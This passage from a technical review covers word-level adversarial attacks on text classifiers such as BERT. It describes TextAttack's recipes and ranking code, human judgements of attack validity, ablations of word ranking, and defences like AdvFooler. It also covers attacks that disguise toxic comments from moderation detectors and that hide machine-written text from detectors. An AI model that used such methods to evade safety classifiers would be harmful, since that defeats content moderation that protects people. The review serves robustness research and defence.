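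The first version of the library came with 16 ready-made attacks, called recipes. Eight of them use greedy search with word importance ranking: BAE, BERT-Attack, DeepWordBug, PWWS, TextBugger, TextFooler, an input-reduction attack, and an attack on translation models called Seq2Sick. Three of the others use greedy search without a ranking, three use genetic algorithms, one uses beam search, and one uses a particle swarm.

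Earlier attacks often edited a text after splitting it into tokens, which could turn "aren't" into "aren'too". TextAttack avoids this by keeping the original text in an object called AttackedText, which can replace or delete a word without disturbing punctuation and capital letters. The library also caches the model's output and the results of the constraint checks for each text, because some searches return to the same text many times. Caching alone made Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm five times faster.

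### The code that ranks words

TextAttack's class for ranked searches is called GreedyWordSwapWIR, where WIR stands for word importance ranking. In the source code, the class has five ways to score words.

| Option | How it scores a word | Recipes that use it |
|---|---|---|
| unk | Replaces the word with the model's "unknown" entry | DeepWordBug, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, Seq2Sick |
| delete | Deletes the word | TextFooler, BAE, input reduction |
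| weighted-saliency | Combines the "unknown" score with the effect of the best replacement | PWWS |
| gradient | Averages the gradients of the word's tokens and adds up the absolute values | A2T, a later recipe |
| random | Shuffles the words | None of the original 16 |

The class computes the ranking once, on the original text, and then changes words one at a time, from highest score to lowest. The random option serves as a baseline.

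With the "unk" and "delete" options, a word's score is the goal function's score for the edited text. This gives the same order as the fall in F_Y, because every fall is measured from the same starting probability. The score leaves out the extra term that TextFooler adds when a deletion changes the label. With two labels, this omission doesn't change the order, but with three or more, TextAttack can rank words differently from the published attack.

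The PWWS option also appears to differ from the published formula. A comment in the code describes the "largest change in score" from replacing a word, but the code uses the new score. This adds 1 − F_Y(X) to every gain before multiplying it by the saliency weight. In "The acting was never dull", F_Y(X) was 0.90 and the weights of "never" and "dull" were 0.32 and 0.21. If their best synonyms gained 0.10 and 0.18, the published formula would give scores of 0.032 and 0.038, so PWWS would start with "dull". The library would add 0.10 to both gains, giving scores of 0.064 and 0.059, and start with "never". The difference matters little when the victim model is almost certain of its original label.

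TextBugger changes more, because the recipe skips the ranking of sentences and makes words unknown instead of deleting them.

GreedyWordSwapWIR works only with transformations that swap or delete words, which excludes CLARE's insertions and merges. A newer option, documented in TextAttack's *Search Methods API Reference*, restricts the ranking to the first N words, which limits the computation needed to attack a very long text.

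### Building TextFooler and changing one part

The TextFooler recipe in TextAttack combines these parts:

| Component | Setting |
|---|---|
| Goal function | Any wrong label |
| Transformation | Replace a word with one of its 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings |
| Constraints on what to change | No stop words, no word twice, no changes to the premise |
| Constraints on the result | Word cosine of at least 0.5, matching part of speech, minimum sentence similarity |
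| Search method | Greedy search, ranked by deletion |

Suppose an experimenter changes only TextFooler's search method, replacing it with greedy search without a ranking. In the earlier example, "Perfect performance by the actor", TextFooler made 10 queries, five of them to rank the words. The new attack skips the ranking but queries every candidate for every word it may change before it picks one. If "perfect", "performance" and "actor" had four valid candidates each, it would make 13 queries.

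The final text could change too. In TextAttack's code, the unranked search picks the text with the highest score rather than the successful text most similar to the original. It would choose "spotless" over "impeccable" even if the sentence with "impeccable" were closer in meaning.

Changing the goal function turns TextFooler into an attack on a translation model while keeping the same replacements and ranked search. Changing the transformation can adapt an attack to another language. Morris and colleagues give the example of PWWS with a French version of WordNet. Raising the minimum cosine similarity between word embeddings from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the search method unchanged but gives it far fewer candidates.

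### Reproduced results and the library in 2026

Morris and colleagues compared success rates from their recipes with those in the original papers. The table shows some of the results.

| Attack | Victim model and texts | Original paper (%) | TextAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | BERT, short film reviews | 86.7 | 88.7 |
| BAE | BERT, short film reviews | 48.3 | 61.5 |
| DeepWordBug | Recurrent network, news | 72.5 | 83.4 |
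| Particle swarm | BERT, SNLI | 78.9 | 91.8 |
| Genetic algorithm | Recurrent network, IMDB | 97.0 | 73.0 |

The TextAttack paper attributes the genetic algorithm's lower success rate to the stricter constraints of the later version it tested, which uses a different language model and compares each replacement with the original word. The particle swarm attack did better than in its own paper, partly because the recipe combines three lists of synonyms and so has more candidates to choose from. In both cases, a change to the search space moved the success rate by more than 10 percentage points.

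TextFooler's success rate on SNLI was almost the same in both versions, at 95.5 and 96.3 percent, but the share of words changed fell from 18.5 to 7.2 percent. The library may count the words of the premise, which the attack can't change, as part of the text.

TextAttack's documentation now lists 24 recipes, 13 of which use greedy search with a ranking. The additions include a modified particle swarm from 2023, an attack that uses invisible characters, and recipes for French, Spanish and Chinese. The library reached version 0.3.11 in August 2026, and Morris and colleagues still describe it as "alpha". It can also rewrite a prompt in several ways and collect a language model's response to each. QData's *Releases* page lists this feature under version 0.3.10. The developers advise against comparing unmodified recipes, because they set their constraints differently.

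A second library, introduced in *OpenAttack* (2021), offered 15 attacks, including some that rewrite whole sentences. It supported Chinese as well as English and could run attacks in parallel. TextAttack has since added Chinese recipes and an option to spread an attack over several graphics processors, so the two libraries now differ less. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which introduced a system for attacking models of Tibetan, describes TextAttack's architecture as relatively rigorous and OpenAttack's as more flexible. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) drew on both libraries when choosing attacks for its experiments.

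### Human judgements of two attacks

TextAttack can also rewrite texts to enlarge a training set. One tool replaces words with neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings that have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This constraint is loose enough that, in one of the developers' examples, the tool turned "the lord of the rings" into "the lordy of the piercings".

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues tested whether examples from two published attacks met the attacks' own constraints. They ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, Yelp and short film reviews, and Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack against a recurrent network on IMDB. They picked 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten answers per example from online workers.

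The workers saw the original and the altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted. They rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues set 4, or "agree", as the lowest acceptable average. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

Earlier studies often asked how similar two texts were, and this wording matters because people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words. Jin and colleagues, for example, asked their judges whether each altered sentence was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original.

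The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 percent of TextFooler's examples and 32 percent of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people seldom make. For example, phrases such as "can't compares" appeared 25 times in the originals and 328 times in the altered texts.

In another test, workers saw single sentences from film reviews and guessed whether each was real or computer-altered. They identified 57 percent of TextFooler's sentences as altered and wrongly labeled 18.6 percent of the originals as altered. Their overall accuracy was 69.2 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

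### Tighter thresholds

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that matched people's judgements. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement at 0.9. Keeping that threshold, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 texts from each level. At 0.98, the raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved.

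They built both thresholds into a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted, which also rejects any replacement that adds a grammatical error. TFAdjusted keeps TextFooler's search method and measures sentence similarity with a version of BERT trained for that purpose. The table compares the two attacks against BERT. MNLI is an entailment dataset like SNLI. People did not rate the entailment texts.

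| Texts | Meaning kept, TextFooler (1–5) | Meaning kept, TFAdjusted (1–5) | Success, TextFooler (%) | Success, TFAdjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1 | 14.8 |

The altered texts were also harder to spot. Workers' accuracy at telling real sentences from altered ones fell from 69.2 to 58.8 percent.

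Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. However, some of the drop in success must be due to the thresholds blocking valid rewrites. Cosine similarity is only a rough guide to whether a word fits, so a minimum of 0.9 excludes good synonyms as well as bad ones. With the invented similarities in the earlier example, TFAdjusted would reject every listed replacement for "perfect", including "flawless". A search limited to valid texts would therefore probably succeed more often than TFAdjusted, though far less often than TextFooler seemed to.

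The researchers also removed each of the three checks in turn. Without the grammar checker, the success rate rose by less than 2 points on every dataset. Without the sentence encoder, it rose to between 23 and 45 percent. Without the word check, it rose to between 53 and 87 percent, and on IMDB reviews it slightly exceeded TextFooler's rate. A very high sentence-similarity threshold therefore did little to limit the attack when any of the 50 neighbours could replace a word.

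Stricter constraints made less difference when Morris and colleagues used the altered texts to train BERT. From 9,595 short film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 successful examples and TFAdjusted only 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, and adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust. Jin and colleagues had reported an improvement in robustness, but it varied so much between training runs that Morris and colleagues suspect the earlier result came from a single lucky run.

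### Search method or constraints

Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for their genetic algorithm. The difference could have come from TextFooler's word ranking or from its looser constraints, which accepted more distant replacements. To separate the two explanations, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under both sets of constraints, attacking BERT on 1,000 short film reviews.

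| Constraints | Search method | Success rate (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Ranked greedy | 91.1 | 18.9 | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0 | 17.2 | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | Ranked greedy | 10.6 | 11.1 | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0 | 11.0 | 4,432 |

The genetic algorithm did better under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's lead had come from its looser constraints. Changing the search method moved the success rate by 1 to 4 points, while changing the constraints moved it by more than 80. The genetic algorithm needed 42 times as many queries as the ranked search with the loose constraints and 164 times as many with the strict ones. Yoo and colleagues later extended this kind of comparison to more search methods.

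### Nine attacks judged by 378 people

Morris and colleagues' study covered only two attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 adults about nine word-level attacks. They ran all nine in TextAttack against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with texts of up to 50 words from IMDB, Yelp and short film reviews.

Each participant read five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals, labeled each one positive or negative, and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Next, they were told how many words had been altered in four more texts and tried to pick them out. Finally, they compared those four texts with their originals.

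Participants chose the correct label for 71.9 percent of the altered texts, compared with 88.8 percent of the originals. They judged 60.3 percent of the altered texts and 21.4 percent of the originals to be computer-altered. When they knew how many words had changed, they found 52.4 percent of the changed words. In the table, "meaning kept" is an average rating on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Correct label (%) | Judged altered (%) | Meaning kept |
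|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved genetic algorithm | Counter-fitted embeddings | 87.5 | 59.1 | 2.58 |
| Greedy attack of Kuleshov and colleagues | Counter-fitted embeddings | 86.8 | 63.9 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic algorithm | Counter-fitted embeddings | 84.2 | 46.5 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.07 |
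| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5 | 68.5 | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4 | 50.6 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4 | 55.9 | 1.70 |

The four attacks that best preserved the label all take their replacements from counter-fitted embeddings, although they use three different kinds of search. Participants labelled texts from BAE and CLARE with accuracy barely above chance. Many of those texts had probably changed sentiment, which would make the classifier's new label correct.

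These results apply to TextAttack's recipes, which may be worse at preserving meaning than the published attacks. The library's component lists for BAE and BERT-Attack omit the antonym filter that both papers describe for sentiment tasks, and its BAE recipe skips the sentence-similarity check for texts shorter than 15 words.

The choice of examples also affects the averages. Dyrmishi and colleagues grouped the texts by the percentage of words changed, in 5-point bands up to 40 percent, and sampled equally from each band. Heavily altered texts therefore carry more weight than they would in an ordinary run of these attacks. Texts with more changes looked more suspicious, which favours the two genetic algorithms in the comparison of suspicion because they never change more than 20 percent of the words. The number of changes had no measurable effect on whether participants chose the correct label.

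One finding may result from a mistake in the analysis. Dyrmishi and colleagues were surprised to find that people were more likely to see grammatical errors in texts they believed a person had written. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the researchers counted "yes" as an error, the finding should be reversed, and participants judged 73.0 percent of the texts they found ungrammatical to be computer-altered, compared with 44.6 percent of those they found grammatical. The same mistake would explain why people reported the most errors in CLARE's texts when they read them alone, but the fewest added errors when they compared them with the originals.

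The new figures for TextFooler partly agree with the 92 percent label agreement that Jin and colleagues reported, since the correct label still applied almost as often as it did to unaltered texts. But a review can stay positive while its details change, and TextFooler did much worse at preserving meaning and naturalness than at preserving labels.

Word replacements cause more trouble in some tasks than in others. In *AdvExpander* (2020), workers judged whether pairs of questions asked the same thing, and their accuracy dropped to 71.5 percent on questions that TextFooler had altered. One replacement changed "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised". In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), however, human judges generally rated TextFooler the best of the methods compared on meaning, fluency and sentiment.

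People also find it hard to write such examples themselves. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which people tried to fool a classifier by changing words in film reviews, with instructions to keep the texts valid. A separate group of readers judged that only 58 percent of the rewrites that fooled the classifier kept their original sentiment.

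### Filtering invalid examples

Researchers can run an attack as it is and discard the bad results afterwards, instead of tightening its constraints. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) did this for attacks that disguise toxic comments so that a detector labels them harmless. A rewrite can succeed by removing the insult, as when one attack changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks", which made the harmless label correct.

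They ran 25 recipes against three detectors, using Wikipedia comments and tweets, and passed the results through a series of automatic filters. After each filter, people judged a random sample of 200 texts.

| Stage | Texts left | Toxic (%) | Natural (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All successful attacks | 936,742 | 88.5 | 79.6 |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8 | 81.6 |
| Bad grammar removed | 425,048 | 88.7 | 80.9 |
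| Unnatural texts removed | 401,782 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| Non-toxic texts removed | 264,672 | 94.2 | 86.0 |

The last filter kept a text only if two language models both classified it as toxic. One was a fine-tuned classifier. The other was a version of Mistral prompted with five examples, and it was only 76 percent accurate. The filter removed about 137,000 texts. If the human samples are representative, about 104,000 of these were still toxic, so the filter discarded about three valid examples for every invalid one. The samples are small, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 to 6 points.

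The filtered set lets researchers test a new detector without running the attacks again, which can take hours. OpenAI's moderation service missed 21.7 percent of the texts from Wikipedia, and Meta's Llama Guard missed 77.2 percent. Zhu and colleagues call these percentages attack success rates, but they include every toxic text that a detector missed, even if it would also have missed the original comment.

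Filtering the training examples made little difference. Before training on any attacks, a DistilBERT-based detector missed 75.0 percent of the filtered test texts. It missed 16.6 percent after training on unfiltered examples and 14.6 percent after training on filtered ones. A second detector did slightly better with the unfiltered examples.

### Human checks in 2025 and 2026

More recent evaluations have used smaller groups or looser standards. *Q-FAKER* (2025), an attack on toxicity detectors that never queries the target model, had four people judge labels, meaning and naturalness. *Breaking the Reviewer* asked readers who knew a scientific paper had been attacked to find the paragraph that revealed the attack, and they had trouble spotting synonym replacements. This differs from the results of Dyrmishi and colleagues, but their texts had at most 50 words, and a few odd synonyms are easier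 to overlook in a whole paper.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a small change. Singh and colleagues describe replacing "Congress" with "Senate" in a news item as subtle, although the Senate is only one of Congress's two chambers.

*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) tested 36 ways of disguising machine-written text from detectors. Three people checked 300 pairs of original and altered texts and judged at least 92 percent of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic. Their agreement was fairly high, with a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But staying on topic is a much weaker requirement than keeping the same meaning. The film review stayed on topic even after TextFooler changed its "riveting" ride to a "baffling" motorbike.

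## 2019 to 2026: experiments on how much the ranking contributes

Researchers measure how much a ranking contributes by running an attack once with its ranking and once with the words in random order. This is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and keeps the rest the same. In the first ablations, attacks did much worse without the ranking, but in later benchmarks, random order often worked almost as well.

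### Attacks without their ranking

Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's ranking with a random choice of words. They kept its method of choosing synonyms and changed the same share of words as the ranked attack did. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Texts | Words changed (%) | Before the attack | After ranked attack | After random attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 16.7 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 68.3 |
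| Short news items | 22.0 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 80.8 |
| SNLI | 18.5 | 89.4 | 4.0 | 59.2 |

Without the ranking, the success rate fell from 87 to 21 percent on film reviews, from 87 to 14 percent on news and from 96 to 34 percent on SNLI.

Much of this drop probably comes from the limit on changed words. In a review of 20 words, 16.7 percent is about three words. If the label depends on one word, three random picks will include it only 15 percent of the time, which is not far from the 21 percent success rate. The limit may also have restricted the random attack more than the ranked attack. The 16.7 percent is an average, so the ranked attack could change more words in difficult reviews and fewer in easy ones. Jin and colleagues don't say whether the random attack could also do this.

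Li, Ma and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on the entailment dataset MNLI, where BERT's accuracy before the attack was 85.1 percent. They also tried reversing the usual order, attacking the least important words first.

| Order of attack | After-attack accuracy (%) | Words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Random | 20.2 | 12.2 |
| Least important first | 27.2 | 15.0 |

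The ranking helped less here than it did for TextFooler. The attack succeeded on 91 percent of the texts with the best order and still succeeded on 68 percent with the worst. The attacked sentences averaged 11 words, and the attack usually changed only one or two of them, so there were few unimportant words to waste changes on.

For the same experiment, the paper lists a similarity of 0.68 for the ranked attack and 0.60 for the other two, but the 0.68 may be a mistake. In the paper's main results, the attack that left BERT with 7.9 percent accuracy has a similarity of 0.55, and 0.68 is the figure for an attack on the premises. The experiment therefore may not be evidence that ranking helps preserve meaning.

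*Breaking BERT* (Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij, 2021) adapted TextFooler to named-entity recognition, in which a model marks the words that name people, places and organisations. The attack replaces words around a name but doesn't change the name itself. For example, changing "bought" to "purchased" in "The Republic of China bought flowers" made BERT recognise only "China" as a place. The attack ranks the surrounding words by deleting each one and adding up the effect on the model's scores for every word of the name.

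On the CoNLL-2003 dataset, the attack made BERT mislabel the whole name in 37.3 percent of cases with the ranking and 9.5 percent without it. Including names that BERT got partly wrong, the figures were 90.1 and 29.6 percent. The ranking probably mattered so much because few words affect how BERT labels any one name. Most successful replacements were within one or two words of the name, and more than three-quarters of the attacks that fooled BERT needed only one change.

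The share of changed words also fell without the ranking, from 13.8 to 6.9 percent. Dirkson and colleagues take this to mean that the attacks needed fewer changes, but it is more likely that only the easiest names, which need a single change, were still vulnerable. The unranked version may also have stopped early. The full algorithm continues until the label changes or no words are left, so it would eventually reach the important words even in random order. The paper does not explain how the unranked version chose its words or when it stopped.

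### The same search space for every method

These ablations each tested a single attack. Yoo and colleagues compared ten search methods, including a random order, in three fixed search spaces:

- neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, and a BERTScore of at least 0.9 between the two texts;
- HowNet replacements, with the same minimum BERTScore;
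- WordNet synonyms, with a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.9.

In all three search spaces, a replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word. The attacks could not change stop words or change any word twice, but they had no limit on queries or on the share of words changed. The table gives results for BERT on Yelp reviews with the first two search spaces.

| Search method | Embeddings: success (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries | HowNet: success (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries |
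|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9 | 8.2 | 61 | 72.3 | 7.5 | 279 |
| Ranked by gradient | 33.2 | 6.2 | 55 | 77.6 | 5.6 | 189 |
| Ranked by deletion | 33.7 | 6.9 | 189 | 91.9 | 5.1 | 364 |
| Ranked as in PWWS | 35.3 | 4.4 | 259 | 95.1 | 3.1 | 1,300 |
| Greedy, no ranking | 39.5 | 3.4 | 810 | 93.2 | 2.5 | 3,668 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7 | 3.2 | 5,546 | 95.6 | 2.4 | 19,810 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2 | 6.6 | 20,279 | 96.6 | 6.1 | 62,346 |

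The percentages of words changed cover only texts that every method attacked successfully, so they compare the methods on the same texts. Each method's query count is an average over all the texts that method attacked successfully.

Ranking by deletion raised the success rate by about 4 percentage points with embeddings and by about 20 with HowNet. The next table shows this difference for all the models and datasets in the benchmark.

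| Victim model and texts | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 3.8 | 19.6 | 0.4 |
| BERT, short film reviews | −0.6 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| BERT, SNLI | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Recurrent network, Yelp reviews | 1.7 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Recurrent network, short film reviews | 1.8 | 12.2 | 0.2 |

With WordNet, the ranking never added as much as 1 point. But it reduced the number of changed words in all 15 comparisons. On Yelp reviews with WordNet, for example, the ranked attack on BERT changed 9.4 percent of the words, while the random one changed 11.2 percent. The ranked attack's texts were also more fluent, with perplexity rising by 99 percent, compared with 125 percent for the random attack.

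Ranking by deletion still changes more words than necessary. With substitutes from embeddings, greedy search without a ranking changed 3.4 percent of words on Yelp, compared with 8.2 percent for a random order. Deletion ranking achieved only 28 percent of that reduction. The figure was also 28 percent with WordNet, and 48 percent with HowNet. PWWS achieved about 80 to 90 percent in all three search spaces, probably because its ranking also counts the effect of each word's best synonym.

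PWWS needed more queries than unranked greedy search in 8 of the 15 comparisons, and its success rate was 2.5 points lower on average. Yoo and colleagues therefore question whether it is worth using. On long reviews, however, PWWS needed far fewer queries than the unranked search.

Ranking by gradient was less reliable. On SNLI with HowNet replacements, attacks that ranked words by gradient succeeded 68.4 percent of the time, compared with 82.6 percent for attacks that used a random order. In 12 of the 15 comparisons, ranking by deletion or by the "unknown" entry did at least as well as ranking by gradient, so an attacker with only soft labels usually loses little without access to the model's weights.

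The best method also depends on the query budget. With a very small budget, random order and gradient ranking were ahead, because neither needs a query for each word before making changes. Ranking by deletion overtook random order as the budget grew, and greedy and beam search later overtook both on the film and Yelp reviews. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and a ranked search for longer texts or when time is short. The particle swarm's success rate averaged only 1.2 points higher than beam search's, but it used 6.3 times as many queries, even leaving out one extreme case.

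### Too few replacements to rank

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, began by trying to improve the search. They adapted zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates gradients from a model's outputs alone and had worked well against image classifiers. Their attack, DiscreteZOO, ranks the words first. For each word, it then queries the victim model with m of the word's neighbours in the embedding space and computes the direction

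(1/m) × Σ_k [(f_k − f_0) / d_k] × u_k.

Here f_0 is the attack's score for the current text, and f_k is its score with neighbour k. The distance to that neighbour is d_k, and u_k is an arrow of length 1 pointing towards it. Neighbours that raise the score a lot over a short distance count most. The attack moves the word's embedding in this direction and picks the nearest real word. If one of the sampled neighbours already changes the label, the attack stops there.

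Berger and colleagues compared this attack with the methods in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, first with the strict embedding constraints and then with no constraints, so that any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours could replace it. They also tested simpler attacks that choose the position and the replacement at random and keep a replacement only if it improves the score. The table gives results for BERT on short film reviews.

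| Attack | Strict: success (%) | Queries | Unconstrained: success (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by deletion | 17.0 | 30 | 99.8 | 16.4 | 148 |
| Random order, best replacement | 16.8 | 13 | 99.6 | 20.2 | 173 |
| Random order, random replacement | 11.5 | 5 | 68.3 | 50.6 | 12 |
| The same, with repeated passes | 17.3 | 15 | 98.7 | 37.5 | 16 |
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4 | 33 | 97.9 | 17.8 | 119 |
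| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8 | 175 | 100.0 | 8.9 | 2,504 |

Under the strict constraints, random order did almost as well as the ranking with fewer than half the queries, because there were so few replacements to choose from. The embeddings cover 65,713 words, and at a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 a word has an average of 0.72 neighbours. Words with at least one neighbour have 2.63 on average, so only about 27 percent of words can be replaced. If the same averages hold in a 20-word review, it has about five replaceable words and 14 candidate replacements, before the checks on part of speech and BERTScore remove some. An attack can try nearly all of these in any order.

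Without constraints, almost every method succeeded on almost every review, so good and poor searches again differed little in success. Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods. Their own attack, for example, beat the ranked searches by about 3 points on film reviews under strict constraints, but fell slightly behind them without constraints.

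The claim that the tasks are too easy depends on what counts as a success. An unconstrained attack that replaces half the words in a review with random neighbours may well change the review's sentiment, and many of its successes may therefore be invalid. Under the strict constraints, random replacements fooled BERT 11.5 percent of the time. That rate is substantial for an attack that makes five queries, but it is too low to show that nearly any synonym will fool the model.

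Beam search still had an advantage in both settings, since it compares changes across the whole text. Without constraints, it also changed barely half as many words as the ranked attack.

### When the order matters

These results are consistent if ranking matters most when an attack can make only a limited number of changes. An attack that picks words in random order then wastes changes on words that hardly affect the label. If it has no limit, it can continue until it reaches the important words, so ranking mainly reduces the number of changes.

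The film-review results support this. When Jin and colleagues limited the share of words changed, random order lowered TextFooler's success rate by 66 points. When Berger and colleagues set no limit, random order lowered the success rate by only 0.2 points, though the attack then changed about four words per review instead of three. Random choices also did badly in the earlier tests of DeepWordBug and TextBugger, which limited the changes too.

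The limit is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If random order needs only one extra word on average, it should still succeed fairly often with a limit of three words. TextFooler also rejects many synonyms, whereas the unconstrained attack could use any of 50. TextFooler can therefore pick an important word at random and still have no usable replacement for it.

Ranking can make little difference even when each word has many candidates. The unconstrained attack had 50 per word and did equally well in either order. Yet with HowNet, which also offers many replacements, ranking raised the success rate on Yelp by almost 20 points, even though Yoo and colleagues set no explicit limit on changes. The minimum BERTScore may have acted as a limit, because it applies to the whole text and each replacement uses up part of the difference it allows. An attack that follows a random order can use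 up this allowance on unimportant words. The particle swarm found a successful rewrite for 96.6 percent of the reviews in the same search space, so most of the reviews on which the random order failed did have a successful rewrite.

The other two search spaces fit this explanation. With embeddings, the minimum BERTScore was the same, but few words had replacements, so an attack was less likely to reach the limit. With WordNet, the similarity check seems to have had less effect than its threshold suggests. Successful rewrites of short film reviews had average similarities of 0.83 to 0.87, below the supposed minimum of 0.9, so the minimum must not have been enforced for every text. This could explain why the order made so little difference with WordNet. Neither benchmark tested the explanation directly by varying the minimum BERTScore and keeping everything else fixed.

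The ranking also helps more on longer texts. With HowNet, it helped the attack on BERT far more on Yelp reviews, which average about 150 words, than on SNLI. BERT-Attack's ablation on short sentences also showed a smaller effect than TextFooler's on reviews and news. A longer text has more unimportant words that an attack using a random order may try first.

### Noise that disrupts the ranking

If an attack depends on its ranking, a defender might protect a model by making the ranking unreliable. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* by adding random noise to a model's hidden layers each time the model processes a text. Their defence, AdvFooler, needs no retraining and no knowledge of the attacker's synonyms.

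The effect on an importance score follows from a first-order approximation. Suppose a defender adds noise with variance ν to every entry of a hidden layer h(X), and let g be the rest of the network, which turns that layer into the score for the correct label. For small noise, the output changes by the noise multiplied by the gradient of g, which gives it a variance of ν‖∇g(h(X))‖². The attacker computes a word's importance by subtracting the output for an edited text X′ from the output for X. If the true importance is I, the noisy one is approximately normal with mean I and variance

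ν × (‖∇g(h(X))‖² + ‖∇g(h(X′))‖²).

The paper's theorem prints the norms without squares, but the variance requires them.

If the attacker queries the original text once and uses that result for every word, its noise shifts all the scores equally, so only noise in the results for the edited texts can change the ranking. In "Perfect performance by the actor", deleting "perfect", "performance" and "actor" lowered the probability by 0.29, 0.06 and 0.04. If the probability measured for each edited text had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the attacker would rank "performance" above "perfect" about 5 percent of the time, but "actor" above "performance" about 44 percent of the time. Noise is therefore more likely to reorder words of similar importance than to move a word below others that matter much less.

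Adding noise can also hide a dominant word. When Hoang and colleagues added it, the top-ranked word in one news item changed from "Airlines" to "Yesterday". They used as much noise as they could while aiming to lower ordinary accuracy by no more than 1 percent. The table shows the results for BERT.

| Texts | Attack | Accuracy without defence (%) | Accuracy with AdvFooler (%) | Queries without defence | Queries with AdvFooler |
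|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news items | TextFooler | 36.8 | 50.1 | 317 | 701 |
| Short news items | BERT-Attack | 46.5 | 53.4 | 338 | 753 |
| IMDB reviews | TextFooler | 11.9 | 49.1 | 439 | 2,759 |
| IMDB reviews | BERT-Attack | 8.9 | 40.7 | 367 | 2,645 |

The attacks could change at most 30 percent of the words in a news item and 10 percent in an IMDB review. A wasted change matters more under a tighter limit, so the larger gains on IMDB are consistent with the ablations. But the reviews are also much longer, so the limit may not be the only reason for the larger gains.

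The noise disrupts the ranking, the attacker's comparison of synonyms, and the test of whether the label has changed. Hoang and colleagues tested an attack that uses only hard labels and so has no probability scores to rank by. Accuracy under that attack still rose from 58.3 percent to between 78.8 and 85.7 percent, depending on the amount of noise. Because an attack can stop at a text that changed the label only by chance, in this test they ran each supposed success through the model five times and took the most common label.

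An attacker could repeat each query and average the results. Averaging 16 results cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter but takes 16 times as many queries. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging would bring the scores closer to their true values, but they did not test it. An attacker with no limit on changes could also skip the ranking and try the words in random order.

AdvFooler adds only 2.6 percent to BERT's running time on IMDB. Two defences that combine predictions from many altered copies of a text, RanMASK and SAFER, made the model more than 20 times slower. RanMASK protected BERT slightly better on news, but BERT's accuracy on ordinary texts was about 4 points lower with RanMASK than with AdvFooler. It is a little unclear how much AdvFooler lowers accuracy on ordinary texts. The paper lists a loss of 0.53 points on news, but BERT's accuracy fell from 95.14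 to 93.67 percent, a loss of 1.47 points.

AdvFooler also works alongside adversarial training. Adding it to a BERT model trained with small changes to its word embeddings raised the model's accuracy on news text under TextFooler attacks from 49.9 to 63.2 percent.

### Finding the altered words

A defender can also try to detect an altered text before acting on the model's prediction. Some detectors rank the words as an attacker would, then test how changing the most important ones affects the prediction.

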